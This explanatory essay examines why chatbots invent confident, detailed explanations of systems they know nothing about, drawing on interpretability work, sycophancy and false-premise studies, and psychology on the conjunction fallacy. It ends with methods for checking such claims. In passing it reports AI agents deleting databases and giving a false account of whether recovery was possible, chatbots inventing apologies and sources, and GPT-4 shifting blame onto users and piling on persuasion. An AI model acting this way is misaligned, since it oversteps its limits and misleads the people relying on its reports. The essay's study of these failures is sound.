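In the prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive because features for known people and known answers were suppressing them. The researchers then turned up those known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and Claude named sports apparently at random, including chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

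A model can recognise a name but lack the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it responded that it could not name one with confidence. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, and Claude refused to answer when the researchers turned these features down substantially. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude recognised the name and so failed to detect that it lacked the answer. Once it was going to answer, a famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess.

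A question about a well-known AI product is similar. Names such as ChatGPT, Grok and Cursor appear all over the web, while most of what happens inside the products is private. If the circuit works for products as it does for people, the familiar name would weaken the refusal without providing any information about the ranking formula or the login code. This is an inference from the Karpathy case, since the experiments used people's names.

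The inference also rests on limited evidence. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. Their substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. To change the outputs, they had to push features well beyond their normal levels, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and its successors may work differently.

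### What the question takes for granted

A question can carry a presupposition, something that must be true for the question to make sense. "Why did you recommend this article?" presupposes that the chatbot recommended it. The question also suggests that the chatbot has information about why it did so. Either assumption can be false. X really had suspended Grok, for instance, but Grok apparently had no information about the reason.

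The blog AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT to explain advice it had never given. In a new conversation with no chat history, the blogger told ChatGPT that it had advised a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The blogger added that the giraffe had made no decisions in a month and was eating the leaves off the courtyard trees, and that the board wanted an explanation and an apology. ChatGPT apologised and said it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits" such as charisma, and had failed to consider the candidate's lack of business sense and opposable thumbs.

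The message looks like a joke, and ChatGPT may have been joining in. Its reply is full of jokes, as a person's might well be. The author therefore also tried an ordinary complaint, that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late. It had given no such advice, but it apologised again and gave an explanation that a gardener would find plausible. It said it had used a generic rule about waiting until after the last frost, which suits tomatoes and beans better.

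*AI Weirdness* goes too far in concluding that every chatbot apology of this kind is a fiction. The PocketOS agent could read its own instructions and commands, whereas ChatGPT had nothing to read about radishes except the complaint. The blog describes individual conversations, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

Even a neutral-sounding question can presuppose that it has an answer the model could know. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

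Researchers have measured the effect with requests that assume a false claim. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. That figure is dated, since models have become much stronger at mathematics. The example is still useful because asking for a proof assumes that the statement is true, much as asking for a reason assumes that the event happened.

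Models sometimes accept a false premise even when they have the knowledge to reject it. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write notes recommending one drug as a safer replacement for another when both names referred to the same drug. In one example, the note had to tell people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, had new side effects. The models could match such names when asked directly, but some still complied with every request. A model asked about a rival's unpublished formula has less reason to reject the question, since nothing in its training text contradicts the idea that a formula exists.

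### Follow-up questions build on the last answer

Suppose the journalist now asks why the rival company chose a cutoff of 0.62. The chatbot might reply that the company's engineers tuned the cutoff on readers' ratings, and that a lower value let in too many unreliable pages. Neither claim has a source, and both depend on a number that the chatbot made up one turn earlier. If the journalist then asks about the ratings, the chatbot may also supply how many there were and when they were collected.

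A model that gives a wrong answer can then make further false claims to justify it, an effect that Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models usually answered first and justified the answer afterwards. If a model had wrongly said that a number was not prime, it then listed false factors. When the researchers asked about these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. The models had therefore often made errors that they were able to detect.

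Newer models often write out their working before they answer, which should make this failure less common. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counted them reliably. Working things out helps only when the model has something to work from, so it can check whether 13 divides a number but cannot derive another company's cutoff. The model's earlier replies also remain in the conversation when the next question arrives.

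Models also tend to go along with what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. The researchers also found that, in the human judgements used to train assistants, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their own views. Training on such judgements can therefore teach a model to agree. Someone who asks for a technical explanation may be more pleased with a detailed account than with an honest "nobody has published this".

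### Challenging an answer can produce more of it

In 2026, several publications reported a study of what happened when management consultants pushed back on a model's answers. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

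Walsh reports that when a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added supporting statistics and other information. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it used a still wider range of appeals. Some replies shifted the blame. In one, it apologised "for the confusion" and then told the consultant that they had supplied no financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested.

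The size of the study is not entirely clear. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244 consultants. Walsh gives 72, but describes them as those who "attempted to validate" GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244.

Downes, an education writer, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, which is several generations old. He also doubts that the business problem has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may not have been defending a mistake, and a student who argued with a professor in the same way might be right. Downes adds that a model asked to validate its answer is doing what its designers intended when it argues for that answer.

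These objections weaken the claim that the model was manipulating people into accepting errors. They matter less for the narrower observation that the model gave more supporting material when challenged, which doesn't depend on which clothing brand was the best investment. The model may have done this partly because the consultants asked it to justify its answers, which calls for more text. It remains to be shown whether current models respond the same way.

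Claude 1.3 gave in when a user questioned its answers, while GPT-4 held on to its recommendations. The different tasks may explain much of the contrast, since a one-word answer is easy to replace and a long business recommendation gives the model plenty to elaborate on. The two patterns can occur together. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the familiar exchange in which a chatbot tells the user that they are exactly right about its error and then makes another one. If the journalist objected to the 0.62, the chatbot might defend it with an account of how the company tested it, or it might apologise and offer 0.58. Neither reply would rest on new information about the search assistant, because the objection contained none.

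### Witnesses who were made to guess

Psychologists have studied similar questioning in people, because police interviewers sometimes press witnesses for details they never saw. In *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation*, Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) showed a film clip to first-graders, third- and fourth-graders, and college students. An interviewer then asked them about the clip. Some questions were about events that had not happened in it, and the interviewer required them to answer even if they had to guess.

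A week later, the researchers told the participants that some of the earlier questions had been about things that never happened, and asked what they remembered seeing. Some participants in every age group remembered seeing things they had made up under questioning, and the children did so more than the students.

In *Interviewing Witnesses*, Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001) varied how the interviewer reacted to participants' guesses. One question asked where a man was bleeding after a fall, although the film did not show him bleeding. If a participant guessed his knee, the interviewer either confirmed the answer as correct or acknowledged it neutrally. Confirmation produced more false memories a week later and made people more confident in them. One to two months afterwards, it also made them more likely to mention the invented events without being prompted.

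The experiments on human witnesses resemble the journalist's conversation up to a point. In both, someone asks about a detail the other party has no information about, gets an invented answer, and reacts in a way that may encourage more. If the journalist replies that the 0.62 makes sense, this approval stays in the conversation and could make the chatbot less likely to withdraw the figure. Research on sycophancy gives some reason to expect that, but the witness experiments cannot establish it.

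The comparison fails in two other ways. The interviewer had to insist on an answer, while DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays after Kalai and colleagues told it to respond only if it knew. The witnesses had also seen the film, so a patient interviewer who let them describe it in their own words could learn something true about it. The chatbot has no equivalent knowledge of the search assistant.

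Another difference is that the witness's memory has changed, so the false detail can come back weeks later in another room, whereas an ordinary conversation does not change a model's parameters. As *AI Weirdness* notes, ChatGPT's promise to give better advice about radishes has no effect on the next conversation. The invented account lasts as long as its text remains in the model's input, which can be longer than one conversation if the product saves notes between chats. Without such notes, a journalist who starts a new conversation may get a different set of invented weights for the same search assistant.

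## Why specific explanations convince

The journalist will probably find the account more convincing as the conversation adds detail about the search assistant. However, each new detail is another thing that could be wrong, so it can lower the chance that the whole account is true but never raise it.

### What each detail costs

Two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone. This is the conjunction rule:

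$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

Let $A$ be the claim that the search assistant drops low-scoring pages, and $B$ the claim that its cutoff is 0.62. $A$ is true whenever both claims are true, but it is also true if the cutoff is 0.58 or 0.7, or if it changes every week.

For a longer account, the probability that everything in it is true is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose an account has five details, each 80 per cent likely given those before it:

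$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

A reader who considered each detail separately would find it likely, yet the account would contain a mistake two times out of three. Even if each detail were 95 per cent likely to be correct, an account with five details would have a 77 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and one with ten would have a 60 per cent chance.

Requiring every detail to be true is a strict standard. If the five details are independent, four will be right on average, which may be good enough, depending on which one is wrong. Replit's agent was right that it had deleted the database but wrong that a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin's next step depended on the second claim.

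### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a more detailed statement to be more probable. They gave 142 students a short description of a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose the more probable of two statements:

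- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five per cent chose the second statement, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge by resemblance. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, and adding feminism makes the statement sound more like her. When they removed the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the mistake.

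But the students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because it appeared next to the longer statement. On that reading, choosing the longer statement is not a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman considered this objection and tried other versions of the task.

| Version of the task | Respondents | Share who erred |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
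| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same ratings, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first statement | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

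The error became less common when the wording ruled out the other reading, so misreading probably explains some of the original 85 per cent, but it doesn't easily explain the 57 per cent who still made it. The revised wording isn't perfect either, because Tversky and Kahneman suspect that some students took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned towards feminism. In another test, they showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65 per cent preferred the invalid one, which was based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist.

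Other critics object to the word "probable", which in everyday speech can mean something closer to "believable". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies. Collins recounts his dispute with Tversky and Kahneman in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In 65 per cent of the answers, the second figure was higher than the first. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share dropped to 25 per cent.

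Tversky and Kahneman think counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Their critics think it leaves only one way to understand the question. If the critics are right, the Linda result is weaker evidence about what people believe and stronger evidence about how they interpret questionnaires.

Unlike the students, someone reading a chatbot's account sees only the detailed version. Two of the less famous experiments are closer to that situation because separate groups judged the short and long versions.

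In one experiment, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and ranked four possible findings by probability. One group's list included the statement that he had killed an employee, and the other group's version added "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23 per cent ranked the killing above drug addiction, another finding on the list, compared with 50 per cent in the second. But the longer statement is true in fewer cases, since it excludes a killing out of revenge or in self-defence. No student saw both versions, so nobody could have read the short one as ruling out the motive in the long one.

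The other experiment took place at a forecasting congress in 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

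Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life. But the result about motives is relevant to the PocketOS confession. The agent said it was trying to "fix" a credential mismatch, which made its account a better story without adding evidence. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses, such as a motive, making the case more coherent but less likely to be true.

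### Witnesses, jargon and the feeling of understanding

The details of an explanation also affect how people judge its source, whereas nobody vouches for the statements about Linda. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, Bell and Loftus (1989) had mock jurors read cases in which the eyewitnesses contradicted each other, and varied how much trivial detail the testimony contained. In a civil case, the relative amount of detail on each side influenced which witnesses the jurors believed and how much negligence they assigned to each party. In a robbery and murder case, detail from the prosecution's witness influenced judgements of guilt. Some jurors explained that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory, both for the trivia and for the culprit.

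That reasoning may be wrong. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. It also cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) that found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty. The honesty finding doesn't necessarily contradict the courtroom result, because a juror can take detail as a sign of a good memory without taking it as a sign of honesty. People make a similar judgement when they take a chatbot's precise answer as a sign that it has information.

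Technical language can also make an explanation more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Both kinds appeared with or without neuroscience that explained nothing further.

One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience version added the claim that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This claim names a part of the brain but doesn't explain why people make the mistakes.

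The raters were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations on average. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of good ones.

Later researchers disagreed about how reliable this finding was. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that attempts to replicate this study and a similar one on brain images had largely failed. In their own experiments, people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their prior beliefs and criticised the same study when it didn't. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little evidence that brain images are unusually persuasive.

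The result for text has held up better than the result for images. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015) lists several experiments that found the effect without any pictures, and one in which a brain image made no further difference. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bennett and McLaughlin later combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but statistically clear effect on laypeople.

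Väth and colleagues found mixed results. In their online study of 430 participants, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and ratings differed about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations. In their classroom study, 887 students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but hardly changed the bad one's. So jargon can make an empty explanation more appealing, but the effect is modest and depends on the reader and the topic.

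None of these experiments used AI jargon. But a chatbot that attributes a search result to "the retrieval layer" is like the sentence about the frontal lobe, because it names a part of the system without explaining how that part produced the result. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features people like in an explanation, such as greater length, more causes, and a label that adds no content. The journalist's chatbot supplied three causes when it gave its three weights.

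People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which can hide the gaps in an account. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in which participants rated their understanding of how 48 things worked, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a 7-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding of those four lower than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003) writes that people were greatly surprised by their own ignorance.

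The ratings may have fallen partly for other reasons. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?", so people may confuse being able to operate a device with understanding what happens inside it. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings after explaining an unrelated phenomenon. People can therefore become less sure that they understand zippers without discovering a gap in their knowledge of them.

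Rozenblit and Keil studied what people thought they already understood, so their results apply only indirectly to someone reading a chatbot's answer, but they do suggest how the journalist could come away feeling informed. Three weights and a cutoff look like a complete mechanism until someone asks how the assistant measures a site's reputation or what it does when two reputable sites disagree, neither of which the account covers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns that people may mistake an AI system's shallow explanation for a deep one, or believe that the system knows more than it does. This is an essay's argument, not the result of an experiment on users.

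### Longer answers from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

The study also measured each model's own confidence, using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. It compared these with the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations, by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' probabilities scored between 75 and 78 per cent, while the readers scored about 59 or 60. The explanations therefore conveyed little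 of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be right.

In a second set of experiments, participants saw one of nine versions of each explanation, which combined three lengths (long, short or none) with three levels of confidence in the model's wording (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

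Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's 39 per cent. People who ask a chatbot about a rival's unpublished formula are likely to depend on the chatbot at least as much.

The stated level of certainty also strongly affected people's confidence, which was much lower when an explanation included "I am not sure", even if the explanation was long. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that models can be trained to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty.

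The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may word their explanations differently. The experiments also varied length, which isn't the same as precision, since a long answer can be vague and "0.62" is about as short as "low". Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone did not explain the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, so the content of the extra words matters too. Researchers still need to test whether chatbot users find a made-up figure more convincing than a made-up generality of the same length.

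### When detail is evidence of knowledge

People have good reasons to trust detail from other people. Suppose an engineer at the rival company tells the journalist that the cutoff is 0.62. An engineer who didn't know the cutoff would have to invent a number, remember it for later questions, and risk a colleague contradicting it, so most would stay vague. The exact figure is therefore evidence that the engineer knows how the assistant works.

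This is compatible with the conjunction rule, which compares two claims on the same evidence. After the engineer has spoken, "the assistant drops low-scoring pages" is still at least as probable as "the assistant drops pages scoring below 0.62". But the engineer's figure is new evidence, and it can make both claims more probable than a vague answer would have. The jurors in the courtroom study may have reasoned this way, which is sound as long as uninformed witnesses rarely give such details.

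Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that condition. Let $K$ mean that the speaker has real information about the system, and $D$ that the speaker gives exact detail:

$$P(K \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(D \mid K)\,P(K) + P(D \mid \text{not } K)\,P(\text{not } K)}$$

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that an informed engineer gives exact detail 80 per cent of the time and an uninformed one 10 per cent. The journalist starts out 50 per cent sure that the engineer is informed. After hearing exact detail, the journalist should be 89 per cent sure:

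$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

A language model gives exact detail much more readily than a person does, because its training has tended to reward a specific guess over an admission of ignorance. It also faces no social penalty for being wrong. Suppose it gives exact detail 95 per cent of the time when it has information and 85 per cent when it doesn't. By the same calculation, seeing exact detail should raise a reader's belief that the model has information from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

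| Speaker | Exact detail if informed | Exact detail if uninformed | Belief after exact detail | Belief after a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Language model | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

With these numbers, a vague answer from the model is more informative than a precise one. A vague answer lowers the journalist's belief from 50 to 25 per cent, because the model is three times as likely to be vague when it has no information. A precise answer changes that belief less, because the model usually gives exact detail whether or not it has information.

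The starting belief also matters, and 50 per cent is far too high for the journalist's chatbot, which had nothing to consult. From a starting point of 5 per cent, exact detail from the engineer would raise the belief to 30 per cent, but exact detail from the model would raise it only to about 6 per cent. Finding out what the model had access to is therefore more useful than judging how precise its answer sounds.

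Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes a hypothetical doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations might still be persuasive, but their vocabulary would not be a sign of clinical experience. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, which can learn true facts from what they read, but it does fit when a model is asked a question whose answer nobody has published.

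The 85 per cent figure also varies between language models, and some, such as GPT-5-mini, decline to answer far more often than others. If a model gave exact detail only 20 per cent of the time when it had no information, the same detail would raise a reader's belief from 50 per cent to 83 per cent. Readers could then treat its precision much as they treat an engineer's, but they would need evidence that the model invents detail this rarely on the kind of question they are asking. A model that rarely invents detail about obscure trivia might do so more often about a famous company's product.

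### Details as something to check

Exact detail gives the reader something to check, even when it is poor evidence that the explainer knows anything. "The assistant prefers reputable sites" would fit almost any set of search results, whereas someone at the company could easily reject "The assistant drops any page scoring below 0.62" if it were false. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about scientific hypotheses, which must risk refutation to be valuable. They note that a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation can be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

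If the journalist confirms the first three of the five details, only two remain uncertain, and the probability that the whole account is true rises from 33 to 64 per cent. If one detail proves false, the account as given is false, though its other claims may still be true.

The calculation assumes that the remaining details were each 80 per cent likely to begin with, and confirming the others doesn't guarantee that. Some claims in an account may come from a document while others are guesses. The PocketOS agent could copy its rules from its input, so Crane's successful check of those rules was no evidence that its stated motive for deleting the database was correct.

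## How to question a model and sort what it says

An account rarely shows which of its claims come from a document and which are guesses, but careful questioning can help to separate them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a neutral question, accept "not publicly known" as an answer, and ask for the basis of each claim before the claim itself.
2. Split the answer into single claims and work out how the explainer could know each one.
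3. Ask about a feature that does not exist.
4. Repeat the original question in fresh sessions.

These steps help a checker decide which claims to pursue and which to drop. They cannot show that a claim is true.

### Wording the question

"Why does the assistant favour big newspapers?" presupposes that it does. The journalist could ask this instead:

> Has the company published anything about how its search assistant chooses which pages to cite? For each point, tell me first where the information comes from and then what it is. "Not publicly known" is a complete answer.

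Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much wording matters by putting each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge to language models in five ways. From mildest to strongest, these were a neutral question, a query that hinted at the claim, a query that treated it as established, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations. The models agreed with false claims more often as the wording grew stronger. With the strongest wording, models in reasoning mode, which write out their working before they answer, left 37 to 70 per cent of false claims unchallenged.

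The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models supported a false claim. About 12 per cent of these answers invented evidence outright, nearly always when the user asked for an article. A journalist who asks a chatbot for a fully referenced explainer on the ranking formula therefore uses the riskiest kind of wording.

A model's answer to a neutrally worded question can still depend on the question's subject. In Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025), a researcher asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw different subjects in ASCII art, which is made of typed characters. The model said it could draw a cat or a mango but had no ability to draw a bomb or death. About three-quarters of the pairs the researcher tried split this way, and none split the opposite way. The word "physically" may have contributed by making the model's answer less certain to begin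 with.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when asked to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For "delicious fish" it listed repositories with web addresses, and for "rotten fish" it apologised that it could not search GitHub directly. The apology was accurate because the model had no internet access in either case, so the repositories it listed did not come from a search.

Anthropic presents these as hand-picked examples and makes no claim about how common they are. The models are also old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already answered the ASCII question consistently. But the examples show why a model's single answer about what it can do is weak evidence. A checker can ask the same question about a harmless subject and see whether the model's claim about its ability changes.

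### Allowing "not publicly known"

Offering this answer gives the model an alternative to guessing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small test that instructed three models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. They made up answers to between 0 and 6 per cent of 50 items and abstained on 76 to 82 per cent. Many of those items came with a passage that lacked the answer, which a model can discover by reading the passage. A chatbot asked about a rival's product has to judge what its training covered, which is probably harder.

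The option can also produce too many refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes questions on which models abstained when "Unknown" was one of the choices. Without that choice, the models got about 66 per cent of them right, against 50 per cent for guessing. A model would get that score if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest, so many of the refusals were reasonable but some were not. In 94.6 to 100 per cent of cases, the models' explanations for abstaining described the question as unanswerable.

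"Not publicly known" is another claim to check, because the company may have published the formula after the model's training ended or on a page that the model's search missed.

### Asking for the basis first

A model writes its answer in order, so if it gives the 0.62 first, whatever it then writes about the source is likely to justify that number, as in the snowballing experiments. If it has to name a source first and writes that it has none, a precise figure would fit poorly with what it has just written. This is an inference from those experiments, and the studies of question wording did not compare the two orders.

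The method fails when the model invents the source too. It might attribute the cutoff to a plausible-sounding post on the company's engineering blog. The journalist is still better off, because a blog post is easier to look for than the origin of a number. Asking for the title, the date and the exact sentence makes the search quicker.

Asking the model to check the question first is less useful. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. When asked directly whether the questions were sound, even the best model mostly judged the faulty ones to be sound. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

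### Splitting the account into claims

Suppose the chatbot ignores the invitation to admit ignorance and replies with this invented account:

> The assistant sends each question to a search engine and reads the pages that come back. It scores every page for reputation. A module the engineers call Heron then drops any page scoring below 0.62. The company set that cutoff after readers complained about unreliable sources. The assistant cites at most five pages in an answer. It left out your newspaper yesterday because your article scored too low.

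Some of the six sentences contain more than one claim, so the table has nine rows. "Possible access" means a way the explainer could have got the information, whether or not it did.

| Claim | Possible access | Checkable? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses a search engine | Help pages or press reports, through training or search | Yes | Open the page that the chatbot names |
| It gives each page a reputation score | Only if the company has published this | Perhaps | Search the company's documents, then ask the company |
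| A module called Heron exists | Published code, a leak or a press report | Perhaps | Search for the exact name with the company's name |
| The cutoff is 0.62 | None known; the company has published no formula | Only by the company | Ask the company, and leave the figure out until it answers |
| Readers complained about sources | News reports or forums | Yes | Find a dated complaint |
| The complaints led the company to set the cutoff | A statement by the company | Only by the company | Set aside until the cutoff has a source |
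| The assistant cites at most five pages | A help page | Yes | Check the page's date, then count the citations in some new answers |
| It left out the newspaper yesterday | The journalist's own message | Yes | Look at the saved answer |
| It did so because of a low score | None; the chatbot had no log of the search | Only by the company | Ask for the log, or test what the claim predicts |

The fourth sentence shows why splitting helps. If the journalist finds real complaints from readers, the whole sentence may seem confirmed, but the complaints aren't evidence that the company set a cutoff in response. The eighth claim is accurate only because the journalist supplied it, and repeating it back makes the ninth sound better informed.

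The checker has to know what was in the explainer's context to fill in the second column. The product's interface may show whether it ran a search and which pages it opened. This is better evidence than the model's own answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's "search" of GitHub shows.

Splitting an account into separate statements can miss claims that the account assumes but never states. All the sentences about scores depend on the assumption that the assistant uses a fixed scoring formula, and a checker who looks only for a source for each number may not question that assumption. A checker also can't determine from the access column whether a claim is true.

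### Asking about a feature that does not exist

A negative control here is a question about something the checker has made up. The journalist could invent a "source-braiding step", search the web to check that nobody uses the name, and ask about it in a new conversation. If the chatbot explains how source braiding works, that shows it will describe a part of this product that it cannot have information about.

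*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on invented names on a large scale. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining pieces of real ones, and removed any that appeared in a web-scale collection of text. Six widely used open models wrongly treated the invented names as real in 16.2 per cent of answers when asked whether the names existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what the names meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made these errors in 2.8 and 35 per cent of answers about invented terms.

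A model can therefore pass when asked "Does the assistant have a source-braiding step?" and fail when asked "How does the source-braiding step work?" The control should have the same form as the question it tests, so if the journalist originally asked how the ranking works, the second question is the fair control.

If a chatbot describes an invented feature, it gives this kind of detail without information, so the detail in its original account is poor evidence that the account was based on information. The original account could still be true. Repeating the control with several invented features can give a rough estimate of how often this happens. The earlier comparison with an engineer assumed a rate of 85 per cent for a language model, which is why the model's exact detail was much weaker evidence than the engineer's. A chatbot that describes eight out of ten invented features is close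 to that rate.

Rejection is harder to interpret. A model that accepts a quarter of invented features would still reject ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time, because $0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$. A model may also reject a feature because its name sounds odd or because a search tool found no results for it, which Jung and Gonen noticed often helps commercial chatbots to abstain. A search about the real ranking system would return plenty of pages, even if none contained the formula, so the chatbot could reject source braiding and still invent the 0.62.

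The models that did best on the invented names also tended to abstain more often on common, real concepts. The journalist should therefore also ask about an obscure feature that the company has documented. If the chatbot rejects both features, it is being cautious about everything, and its rejection of the invented one is little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

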